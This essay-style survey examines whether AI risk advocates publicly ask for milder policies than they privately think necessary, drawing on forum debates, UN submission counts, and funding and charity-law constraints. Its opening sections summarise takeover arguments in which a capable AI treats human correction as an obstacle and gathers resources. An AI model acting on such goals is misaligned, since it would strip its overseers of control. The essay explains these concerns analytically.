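# Self-censorship in AI risk advocacy and the gap between private and public policy asks

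## Who lobbies on AI risk, and what they ask for

AI risk advocates try to persuade governments, voters and companies to guard against harm from artificial intelligence. Many of them believe that AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Some of these advocates publicly ask for much milder measures than they privately think the danger calls for. Advocates disagree, often sharply, about whether this is good tactics or a kind of dishonesty.

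### The danger

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The term does not cover deepfakes or job losses, however severe the harm.

Most of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading companies are trying to build it. A contributor to the British political site LabourList called it their "explicit end goal" in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), and objected that even the developers do not know how to control an AI smarter than themselves.

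The worry arises because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot yet inspect a trained system to see what it will pursue in situations that the training did not cover. If a weak system ends up pursuing something slightly different from what they wanted, they notice and correct it. But if the system is far more capable than they are, the argument goes, their attempts at correction become an obstacle to its goal, and money, computers and energy become useful to it almost regardless of what the goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a very capable AI whose single aim is to make paperclips and which, without any malice, turns more and more of the Earth's materials and land over to that purpose. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), retold the story for a Chinese readership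 and added that even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, hundreds or thousands of small operations can add up to a result its designers never imagined.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and some well-placed researchers have put numbers on the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a Shanghai conference in 2025 that the chance of AI getting completely out of control was 10 to 20 percent, as Zhong Yan reported. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Both estimates are personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences to base them on, and other experts reject them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI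 scientist, regards the idea of an AI takeover as largely a projection of human behaviour onto machines.

The defences are easier to assess than the odds. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This warning can be uncomfortable even for someone who thinks Hinton's figure is far too high.

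### The people

Think tanks do research and turn it into briefings and draft rules for officials. The work of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a typical think tank in Britain, is best suited to civil servants with a decision to make. Campaign groups speak to the public, or to companies in public. One such group, PauseAI, asks for a pause on AI development. Another, Stop the AI Race, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The crowd was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a long Transformer article on the movement's politics.

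Much of the early money came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Its largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Many of the field's prominent figures share donors, as Transformer noted, so a few funders' views about what is sensible to say can reach many organisations. The AI industry has its own network of political funds, Leading the Future, backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million.

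Company staff are in an odd position because some of them are building the technology they warn about. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." Governments still take their views seriously. Before speaking on AI in November 2026, the British prime minister phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask how worried they were.

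AI risk advocates lobby ministers, legislators, their aides, and the specialists whom governments now employ. They use both inside lobbying, which means persuading officials privately through access and expertise, and outside lobbying, which means building public pressure on officials through protests, petitions, the press and elections. The distinction matters here because inside lobbyists need officials to keep meeting with them, while outside lobbyists need a message that the public can repeat.

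For years the field worked almost entirely in private. Its members expected more from closed meetings than from press coverage, and some feared that public attention would itself set off a race to build superintelligence. That has changed, though not everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has done as much as anyone to shape the argument that AI could cause human extinction, long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. Its president, Nate Soares, has since co-written a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and spoken at the March protest. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, also met Senator Bernie Sanders in February.

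Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would be a mistake. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he fears that a badly run movement would squander both. He also expects a coalition built around data centres and child safety to eventually drop the issue of extinction risk. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that organised constituencies will shape what it passes.

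### The range of asks

A policy ask is a specific measure that an organisation requests from a government or legislator. Asks on AI differ in how much they would cost a developer and in how many parties have to agree before they take effect.

Disclosure and incident reporting are among the milder requests. Developers would tell the authorities what they know about their models' dangers and report incidents, but would remain free to build what they like. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made this request on 30 November 2026, when he called for developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The benefit is mostly indirect, because the reports help officials see whether stronger rules are necessary.

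Mandatory testing goes further than disclosure, because a developer can fail a test. In September 2025 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. The bill would bar developers from releasing such systems unless they took part. The strength of a testing rule depends on what happens after a bad result, and if nothing does, the rule is only a disclosure requirement that yields better data.

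Under a licensing system, developers need a regulator's approval before they can proceed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for this in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke the rules. A request this strong can therefore come from within the industry as well as from its critics. Liability, which advocates often discuss alongside licensing, requires no permission but makes the developer pay for damage afterwards, in the hope that insurers and investors will demand care beforehand. No court would remain to award damages after an accident that killed everyone, so liability can reduce the risk of extinction only by changing behaviour in advance.

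The remaining asks involve stopping AI development. A weak form of this already exists in responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which are companies' commitments to tie further AI development to safety measures. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Under an RSP, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities and the matching safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop until they are. An RSP binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it, as Anthropic has done more than once.

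The Stop the AI Race protesters wanted each chief executive to commit to pausing if all the others do. This pause would depend on what rivals do, whereas a pause under an RSP depends on what the company finds in its own models. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and may not slow the field much, while a promise to stop together doesn't require a company to do anything until everyone has made it. That is also its weakness, since an executive who expects one rival to refuse can sign without expecting to have to pause. Someone also has to check that the others have stopped.

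Under an internationally agreed slowdown, states would check compliance. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Advocates of such deals usually argue that inspectors could count the hardware, since training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few firms can make. It is unclear whether two rival powers would let the inspectors in.

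The strongest ask is a prohibition on superintelligence, which a public statement called for in 2025. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in a British parliamentary magazine, later urged Burnham's government to take this up, arguing that even the makers of the most advanced systems may be unable to control them reliably. A prohibition is narrower than a general pause because it would leave medical software, chatbots and most other AI alone. It is stronger in that it forbids the companies' declared goal, and it would work only if it held in every country able to build superintelligence. Legislators would also have to define superintelligence before anyone had one to measure, so such proposals tend to come back to limits on chips and training.

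Which of these policies an advocate feels able to ask for publicly depends partly on the Overton window, the range of policies that can be proposed at a given time without seeming extreme. An advocate who wants a prohibition but judges that it lies outside the window may ask for incident reporting and keep the wish for a prohibition private. Another with the same beliefs may ask for the prohibition anyway, hoping that repetition will make it sound ordinary. The window was shifting quickly in late 2026.

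### What governments were saying by December 2026

The journalist Rowland Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not regard AI as a priority in itself when he was about to become prime minister. But on 30 November, speaking to the committee of MPs that questions prime ministers, Burnham said nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His reason, close to the one advocates give, was that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling. The same day, at his request, the AI Security Institute released de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's two directors briefed him on the growing risks. Burnham promised to put AI at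 the top of the agenda when Britain takes the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" there.

The measures Burnham proposed were much milder than the warning. He wanted openness, incident reporting, independent expert checks on how developers manage the risks, safeguards to keep the technology from bad actors, and ways for people to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluators, but the Prime Minister's Office announced no legal duty to accept testing. The lack of a legal duty matters in practice. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey had questioned Burnham about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, as AJ Bell noted.

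In China, the most striking language appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. On 16 November, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later, in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The passage is a single sentence in a long essay that gives far more room to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. Qing Yuan proposes a gradual and flexible framework for international cooperation. Zhong Yan, writing for the same site in July, had ruled out refusing to develop AI.

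The US and Chinese governments had also begun to talk to each other about AI risk. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said that humans must keep control of AI, and President Donald Trump said that it concerned the future of humanity, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), using a term that would have been hard to imagine in the title of a diplomatic meeting a few years earlier.

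Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, and Trump listed superintelligence alongside farm goods and energy as an area for cooperation. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions no such agreement.

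No government had by then adopted a halt, a negotiated slowdown or a ban on superintelligence. The United States and China, the two countries any such deal would need most, were not close to an agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

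## What the gap is, and the evidence that it exists

An organisation that asks for incident reporting may want nothing more, or it may privately want a ban on superintelligence, and its request would read the same either way. Anyone who claims that advocates are holding back therefore needs evidence of what they believe, which is much harder to get than evidence of what they asked for.

### Beliefs, policies and statements

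Four things are easy to run together here:

- an organisation's belief about the risk, meaning how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and what form it expects one to take
- its first-best policy, which is what it would choose if political feasibility were no constraint
- its second-best policy, which is what it thinks most worth requesting once it takes feasibility into account
- its public statements, both about the danger and about what governments should do

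The dispute over AI advocates is about whether their public statements, which are all that outsiders can observe, give a fair picture of what they believe and want. Asking for a second-best policy is ordinary politics and doesn't conceal anything by itself. For example, a charity that would like to abolish child poverty can ask for a higher benefit rate without anyone feeling deceived.

Such statements can be candid in two ways. Risk candour means saying plainly how large one thinks the danger is and what form it takes. Ask candour means saying plainly which policy one ideally wants, whatever one is requesting now.

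People can be open about the danger they see in AI without being open about the policy they want. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was accused of this in autumn 2023. ControlAI, a group campaigning against responsible scaling policies as too weak, had a truck drive round London's Parliament Square playing a clip in which he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 50 percent chance of doom overall. At about the same time, a furious post called *Lying is cowardice not strategy* (2023) accused him of "the loudest silence" on whether AI development should stop. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and he usually added that this would be costly, politically hard and in need of clearer evidence. If that is accurate, he had been candid about the policy as well as the danger,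 and his critics were really objecting that he did not share their conclusion.

### Three gaps

An organisation leaves the risk unnamed when it does not publicly mention the danger that motivates its work. It might recommend audits as sound administration without mentioning what it fears they will find.

An advocacy group substitutes a milder risk when it names some other danger in place of the one that motivates it. The usual example is a group that worries chiefly about AI taking over but talks to officials about biological weapons. Everything the group says may be true. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) gives the example of saying that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. He counts this as evasive only when the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing. The same remark would be candid from a biosecurity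 specialist who doubts that superintelligence is coming, so a transcript alone can't show whether a speaker is being evasive.

An organization understates its ask when it requests less than it thinks necessary and lets its audience assume that the request would be enough. In their 2023 post, Leahy and Gabe describe how people talk themselves into this. They start from the view that a halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work) would be good but is infeasible, so they advocate something feasible instead. Then they worry that people will stop listening to them about the feasible measure if they express a belief or proposal that sounds extreme, so they decide to be tactical in what they say, while avoiding outright lies. Until that decision, they have only chosen a second-best policy. The gap opens when they stop telling people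 about the policy they think is best. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, but whether it is lying is a separate question from whether it happens.

Self-censorship means holding back a belief for fear of how others will react, when no rule forbids stating it. People on both sides tend to use the word more broadly, for any gap between private and public positions. But a group that leaves out extinction for lack of space creates such a gap without censoring itself.

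### What can look like a gap

Someone who is honestly uncertain has no firm belief to hide. At a Senate hearing, the committee's chair asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said "I don't know" and moved on to measures that would be useful in either case. Readers of *Lying is cowardice not strategy* argued about this answer. One thought it misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Another replied that the question was largely about timing and took the answer as ordinary uncertainty about that. Both were guessing at what Matheny privately thought. A person whose estimate ranges from nearly zero to 50% can decline to give a number without hiding anything, unless they let the senator believe that the top of the range is low.

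Critics find it harder to allow for real disagreement, because they tend to assume that anyone who shares their fear shares their remedy. Leahy and Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately believe that all AGI progress should already have stopped, and that without a stop there is more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. A commenter on friendly terms with the accused groups replied that many people in them don't believe this, because they expect policies short of a pause to bring the risk below 10 percent. The commenter thought that well-implemented responsible scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring it below 5 percent. Someone with this view supports a scaling policy on its merits, not because a halt is out of reach. The other gaps can also reflect sincere views, since some people who talk about bioweapons fear them most, and some who name no catastrophe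 don't expect one.

Finally, an organisation may move in small steps and say so. Suppose a group tells a minister, "We want a ban, and today we ask for audits." The group is requesting less than it thinks necessary, but it has not understated its ask, because the minister knows it wants more. It still hasn't said why it wants a ban, and the minister might suppose that it objects to job losses. To show risk candour as well, the group would have to mention extinction.

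The answer also depends on which audience hears which part of the group's position. A group that calls for a ban on its website but mentions only audits to the minister is being candid with its supporters but not with the minister. Soares thinks advocates can state their full position and still get along with policymakers. He suggests telling a senator what one believes, adding that the senator need not agree, and offering to work together wherever their interests overlap.

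### The joint submission

The fullest first-hand account of a gap comes from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a think tank in Paris. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) describes a joint submission that around ten civil-society organisations prepared for an international consultation. The final text refers repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but names no risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters wanted the submission to gain them access, and they feared that senior officials would dismiss it before reading the rest if it named a danger the officials might not believe in.

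CeSIA was invited to co-sign. After two weeks of back and forth, during which he pressed the drafters to name the risks, Segerie declined and sent a separate submission that named them. He calls the drafters thoughtful people who made a defensible bet about a particular audience.

Segerie saw the negotiation, so he can report why the risks were missing from the letter, which its readers could only guess. But he names neither the organisations nor the consultation, so others can't check his account against the letter or with the other signatories. He also runs an organisation that does the kind of advocacy he recommends, and he tells readers to discount what he says accordingly.

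Segerie's evidence for what the others privately believe is weaker than his evidence for what they wrote. He notes that most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI that CeSIA helped to organise. The call did not specify the limits, but according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Global call for AI red lines*, it suggested several, such as bans on designing bioweapons, on mass surveillance and on AI impersonating people. An organisation could therefore sign it out of concern for privacy. Segerie may well know these people's views from conversation, but readers would then have to take his word for them.

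Segerie is more convincing about CeSIA itself, because there he is admitting a fault. When the think tank revamped its website, someone persuaded the team to remove the page about risks, which he now thinks was an error. He says the same about a detailed explanation that disappeared from the red lines campaign's FAQ. A reader then found that CeSIA's online summary of its contribution to a United Nations consultation listed weapons of mass destruction, biological risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and child safety, but left out loss of control. In the same post, Segerie calls loss of control probably more urgent than biological risk. He replied that the website accounts for about 1 percent of CeSIA's impact and exists mostly to open doors, and that the page on risks would go back up at some point.

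This is the best-documented case available, since the belief and the public text come from the same organisation in the same summer. It is also a mild one, because Segerie stated the belief publicly under his own name. An official would have found it by reading LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates, but not by looking up CeSIA.

Segerie also makes the much larger claim that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with him obfuscate their messages in public. He does not say how many think tanks he means.

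### The count of UN submissions

Segerie also tried to measure the silence. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual forum open to all member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Organisations and individuals sent in written submissions beforehand. Segerie's team collected 1,534 of them and searched for exact strings of letters. "Cyber" appeared in 518, about 34 percent. Biological risk came up in 32, or 2 percent. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one.

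A search like this misses submissions that describe the danger in other words. A reader had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check each submission for any discussion of loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar, and it found 108 that raised such concerns, or 7 percent. One came from MIRI, which talks openly about extinction. The model picked out a sentence about systems that act in ways their developers "cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct", which a search for "takeover" would miss. Other submissions are hard to classify even for a careful human reader. CFG, a European think tank, warned of an "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans" to opaque systems, which may or may not be the same concern.

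Segerie accepted that the search had been too narrow and added the 7 percent figure to the post. He then used another model to recheck 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged as about AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of them described the risk in existential terms, such as extinction or human disempowerment. That is 0.6 percent of all submissions, and he kept his claim that explicit mentions of existential risk stay below 1 percent. At least 44 of the 108 submissions the reader counted were not among the 64 he rechecked, so nine is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. Neither recount included an error rate.

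So the subject is rare in these documents, though less rare than the first count suggested. Segerie reads the low figure as self-censorship, but this does not follow, because most of the people who wrote to the UN had no belief in extinction risk to censor. By his figures, about 45 non-technical organisations worldwide work on AI safety governance. If each had sent a submission warning of extinction, they would have made up 3 percent of the submissions.

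Some respondents reject the idea outright. The AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson asked the UN for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" (Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*). In a joint submission, an Indian research centre and an international digital-rights alliance, CCG and GNI (2026), asked for the dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. Outside the consultation, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had already argued in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that talk of superintelligence weakens AI governance. These are open disagreements, so it would be wrong to count them as silence about extinction.

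The form gave even worried respondents a reason to leave things out. It limited at least some answers to 300 words, as Bryson's response shows, and one question asked respondents to choose their priorities from themes the General Assembly had already set, according to the copy the OECD (2026) filled in. A group that wanted to influence the agenda might sensibly write about those themes.

The subject was not taboo at the UN either. On the eve of the meeting, UN News used the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the headline of *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), although the phrase need not mean extinction. During an earlier UN consultation, the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, complained in its *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* that the draft report "conspicuously omits explicit reference" to existential risk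 in some places.

### Interviews, advice and a dinner

The evidence that advocates substitute one risk for another comes from conversations. One commenter on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* had talked to a number of people in or near AI policy jobs in 2023 while helping to evaluate a grant. The commenter's main example was the argument that advanced AI should be regulated because it could help someone build a bioweapon. The commenter believed that most people who made this argument did think bioweapons were a real risk, but that many or most were more worried about an AI takeover and led with bioweapons because officials would find them easier to take seriously.

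This would be a clear example of substitution if it were established. But the commenter did not say how many people took part or quote any of them, described much of the account as guesswork, and admitted to not being closely involved in AI policy. The commenter also expected some of these people to deny being more concerned about takeover, or to say they did not know which risk was biggest. An outsider could not tell whether such answers were true.

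Some advocates openly recommend substitution to sympathetic audiences. Under Segerie's post, a commenter on the edges of Washington politics advised people to warn officials about terrorists using AI to make a virus or a nuclear weapon, because that is much easier to sell than an AI that escapes the lab and ends humanity. The commenter had persuaded someone with the first story and could not name anyone who had persuaded a political operator with the second. The commenter hoped, with low confidence, that whoever drafted the eventual law would cover the other dangers too. Another commenter was happy to skip the "x-risk lecture" and talk to voters about racist AI, as a way to introduce the problem of controlling AI at all. Both commenters are pseudonymous and neither speaks for an organisation, but they are describing their own practice, which makes their accounts better evidence of it than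 a critic's would be.

Soares's best-known example comes from a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described AI improving itself until a superintelligence wiped out humanity, a process that might begin in as little as three years.

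Soares told this story in a post asking readers to pre-order his book, and he says he is not free to share all the details of such dinners. The guests seem to have misjudged this official, but they were holding back only if their own fears were larger than the one they mentioned. Soares, who knew them, thought they were. He says others have suggested to him that elected officials may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. In that case, the dinner would also be weak evidence of what the official believes.

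In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, insiders discuss how much sympathy governance staff deserve for keeping some of their motives and affiliations private. One of them had once been as critical as Conjecture (Leahy and Gabe's company) but softened after moving to Washington. The participants take it for granted that staff keep these things private, which is some evidence that they do, because the person defending the practice used to criticize it.

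Much of the remaining testimony comes from a small circle. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most AI policy organisations care too much about respectability and the Overton window. Gabriel Alfour is also the "Gabe" of the 2023 post, so his two accusations are not independent observations. He also devised the campaign plan that ControlAI now follows.

At least one person in Washington has had the opposite experience. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on effective altruism's influence there, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who said warnings about existential risk were "constantly in your face" and were crowding out the question of whether the risk was real. The researcher spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding. People who doubt the risk evidently censor themselves too, at least when their funders believe in it.

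### What a proper measurement would need

No survey seems to have compared what AI risk advocates say anonymously with what their organisations say in public. Segerie cites a survey of AI safety leaders from a February 2026 summit, which found that they ranked advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities, but it does not show whether they say less in public than they believe. The problem is more acute for employees of AI companies, because their employers are party to the dispute.

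A better study would begin with a list of organisations motivated by catastrophic risk. Researchers would compile it without looking at public statements, perhaps from grant records, because a list based on public statements would miss the groups that keep quiet. Staff would say anonymously how likely they think a catastrophe is, which danger worries them most, what policies they would ideally want and which they think are worth requesting now. Coders who had not seen those answers would then grade the organisation's website, testimony and submissions on the same points. The study would also have to ask why anything was missing, since an organisation might leave something out because it feared a reaction or because it had only 300 words.

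Anonymity would be hard to protect. Segerie puts the field at about 500 people, of whom perhaps a fifth do advocacy rather than research, and in a group that small a job title and a country can identify someone. A list experiment is a partial remedy. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have left the danger that worries me most out of a public document because of how people might react." Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the second group's average is higher by 0.4, the sensitive statement is probably true of about 40 percent of respondents.

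That protection makes the estimate less precise. If all 100 or so advocates answered, in two groups of 50, and their totals typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error would be roughly 39 percentage points in either direction. A result of 40 percent could then mean that almost nobody was holding back or that most people were. Including all 500 people would cut the margin to about 18 points, but most of them would be researchers, who may never have had to decide what to tell a minister.

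Drafts of joint letters would take less work to study and might be more informative. These letters go through several versions, and if the organisations released the old ones, anyone could see which dangers the early versions named and when later versions dropped them.

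## Why an organisation holds back

The joint letter that Segerie declined to sign left the risks out because its drafters feared officials would stop reading. Other organisations hold back for other reasons, several of them respectable. In each case, there is a case for leaving extinction out only if mentioning it would itself do the harm. If officials are put off by the demand for a ban, an organisation can ask for something smaller and still say that it fears extinction.

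### Access to officials

Some argue that a group that wants officials to listen should not mention human extinction, because officials have very little time for AI. A congressional aide may spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about it, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee's account of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025. Aides would rather give that time to experts than to campaigners, and a group that warns of extinction sounds like it is campaigning.

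Segerie wants more candour but says he takes this concern seriously. CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because officials see it as a serious organisation, and he thinks purely campaigning groups can only get so far in international institutions. Civil society also gets few meetings. He cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels and counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported after attending the 2026 summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, because many of them hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea.

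CAIP, however, talked openly about catastrophic risk and promoted a licensing law, and its staff still had more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. Its candour evidently did not prevent it from getting meetings, though its former employee admits that nobody really knows what they achieved. The same may not be true in Geneva or Brussels, because the organisers of an international meeting choose their guests, while congressional aides see petitioners of every kind.

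Soares suspects that many advocates have never properly tested this fear. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says people confuse "I'd be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over poorly". Someone who mentions extinction apologetically and gets a cool reception learns little about how a confident speaker would have done. This is a fair point, but it makes his view hard to refute, because he can blame any bad meeting on the speaker's nerves.

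Keeping access to officials can justify choosing when to raise catastrophic risk. Segerie himself thinks it sometimes makes sense not to be blunt at a first meeting, if the group can win a useful recommendation that doesn't depend on the official understanding that risk. Access is a much weaker reason for never raising it, because a group that believes in the danger wants access largely to talk about it. Segerie suggests that a think tank that won't discuss the risk under its own name can still invite researchers who will.

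### Money

Most organisations in this field have few donors to choose from. If a group's donors prefer caution and it could not replace them, its staff have reason to say only what those donors are comfortable with, even if no one tells them to. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, so its opinions matter most.

Those opinions were tentative for years. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser's *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* listed measures he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome, including a licence requirement for developers of the most advanced models. He worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but stressed that the opinions were his own and might easily change. About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help.

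The hesitation was about remedies, and Muehlhauser was fairly plain about the danger. He thought that the United States generally regulates too much, but that ambitious regulation is warranted when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A grantee reading this would have had reason to be careful about which policy to request, but no reason to avoid the word "extinction". The Washington researcher who spoke anonymously feared losing funding for seeming to doubt the risk.

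Grantees may still misjudge what a funder will tolerate. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted on a forum under his username, Muehlhauser later complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team does and doesn't fund, and why. Even after his clarification, a reader wondered whether Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, was closed to right-of-centre policy work. If people who follow the funder closely have to guess, an applicant may well guess cautiously.

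More recently, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argued that many people joining research organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that build up the field. Segerie welcomed this as close to his own argument. Bergal was arguing for recruitment and training, though, and Segerie wanted to add lobbying.

At first sight, CAIP seems to have gone out of business because it was candid. It spoke openly about catastrophic risk, and its model law combined licences with independent auditors and emergency powers. It also backed smaller measures that were more likely to pass, such as whistleblower protection. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it could not get money from its traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days unless others stepped in.

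The former employee began writing about the closure believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of them blamed CAIP for hiring too quickly, lacking technical expertise, and losing two founding members early on amid disagreements about direction. Funders also set a high bar for any advocacy group, because a clumsy lobbyist might turn AI into a party issue or help to entrench a bad law, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes effort. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed CAIP more than once, and *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* says its author knew of no funder that had turned CAIP down without at least a brief look.

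This account gives no sign that anyone withdrew money because CAIP talked about extinction. It is more believable because its author had strong reason to blame the funders but blamed them less than expected.

The imbalance between research and advocacy is easier to establish. Segerie puts the ratio in US AI governance at 3.6 researchers per advocate. Green-Lowe estimated three, and the former employee thought five was more realistic. The former employee added that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy and that the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. These funding priorities would explain why few people are available to warn a minister, but not why an organisation would avoid mentioning extinction, since researchers can write about it too.

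An organisation that would close without its main grant has a reason to ask for policies that its funder can defend. If the funder gives because of the danger from AI, the organisation has much less reason to hide that danger.

### Charity law

US charity law requires less silence than people assume. Charities may lobby, and warning Congress about extinction is not in itself lobbying.

Most American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. The law forbids these charities to support or oppose candidates for office. It allows them to lobby, as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of their activities. Congress did not define "substantial", which makes cautious lawyers nervous, but since 1976 most charities have been able to choose fixed spending limits instead. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends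 on its mission in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission can therefore spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on urging the public to contact legislators.

Under these limits, a charity is lobbying when it gives legislators or their staff its view on specific legislation. Telling a senator that AI might kill everyone is not lobbying. Asking the senator to vote for a bill is lobbying however ambitious the bill is, so requests to support a ban on superintelligence and to support incident reporting both count against the same allowance. A balanced study that concludes in favour of a ban generally doesn't count as lobbying, as long as it doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators.

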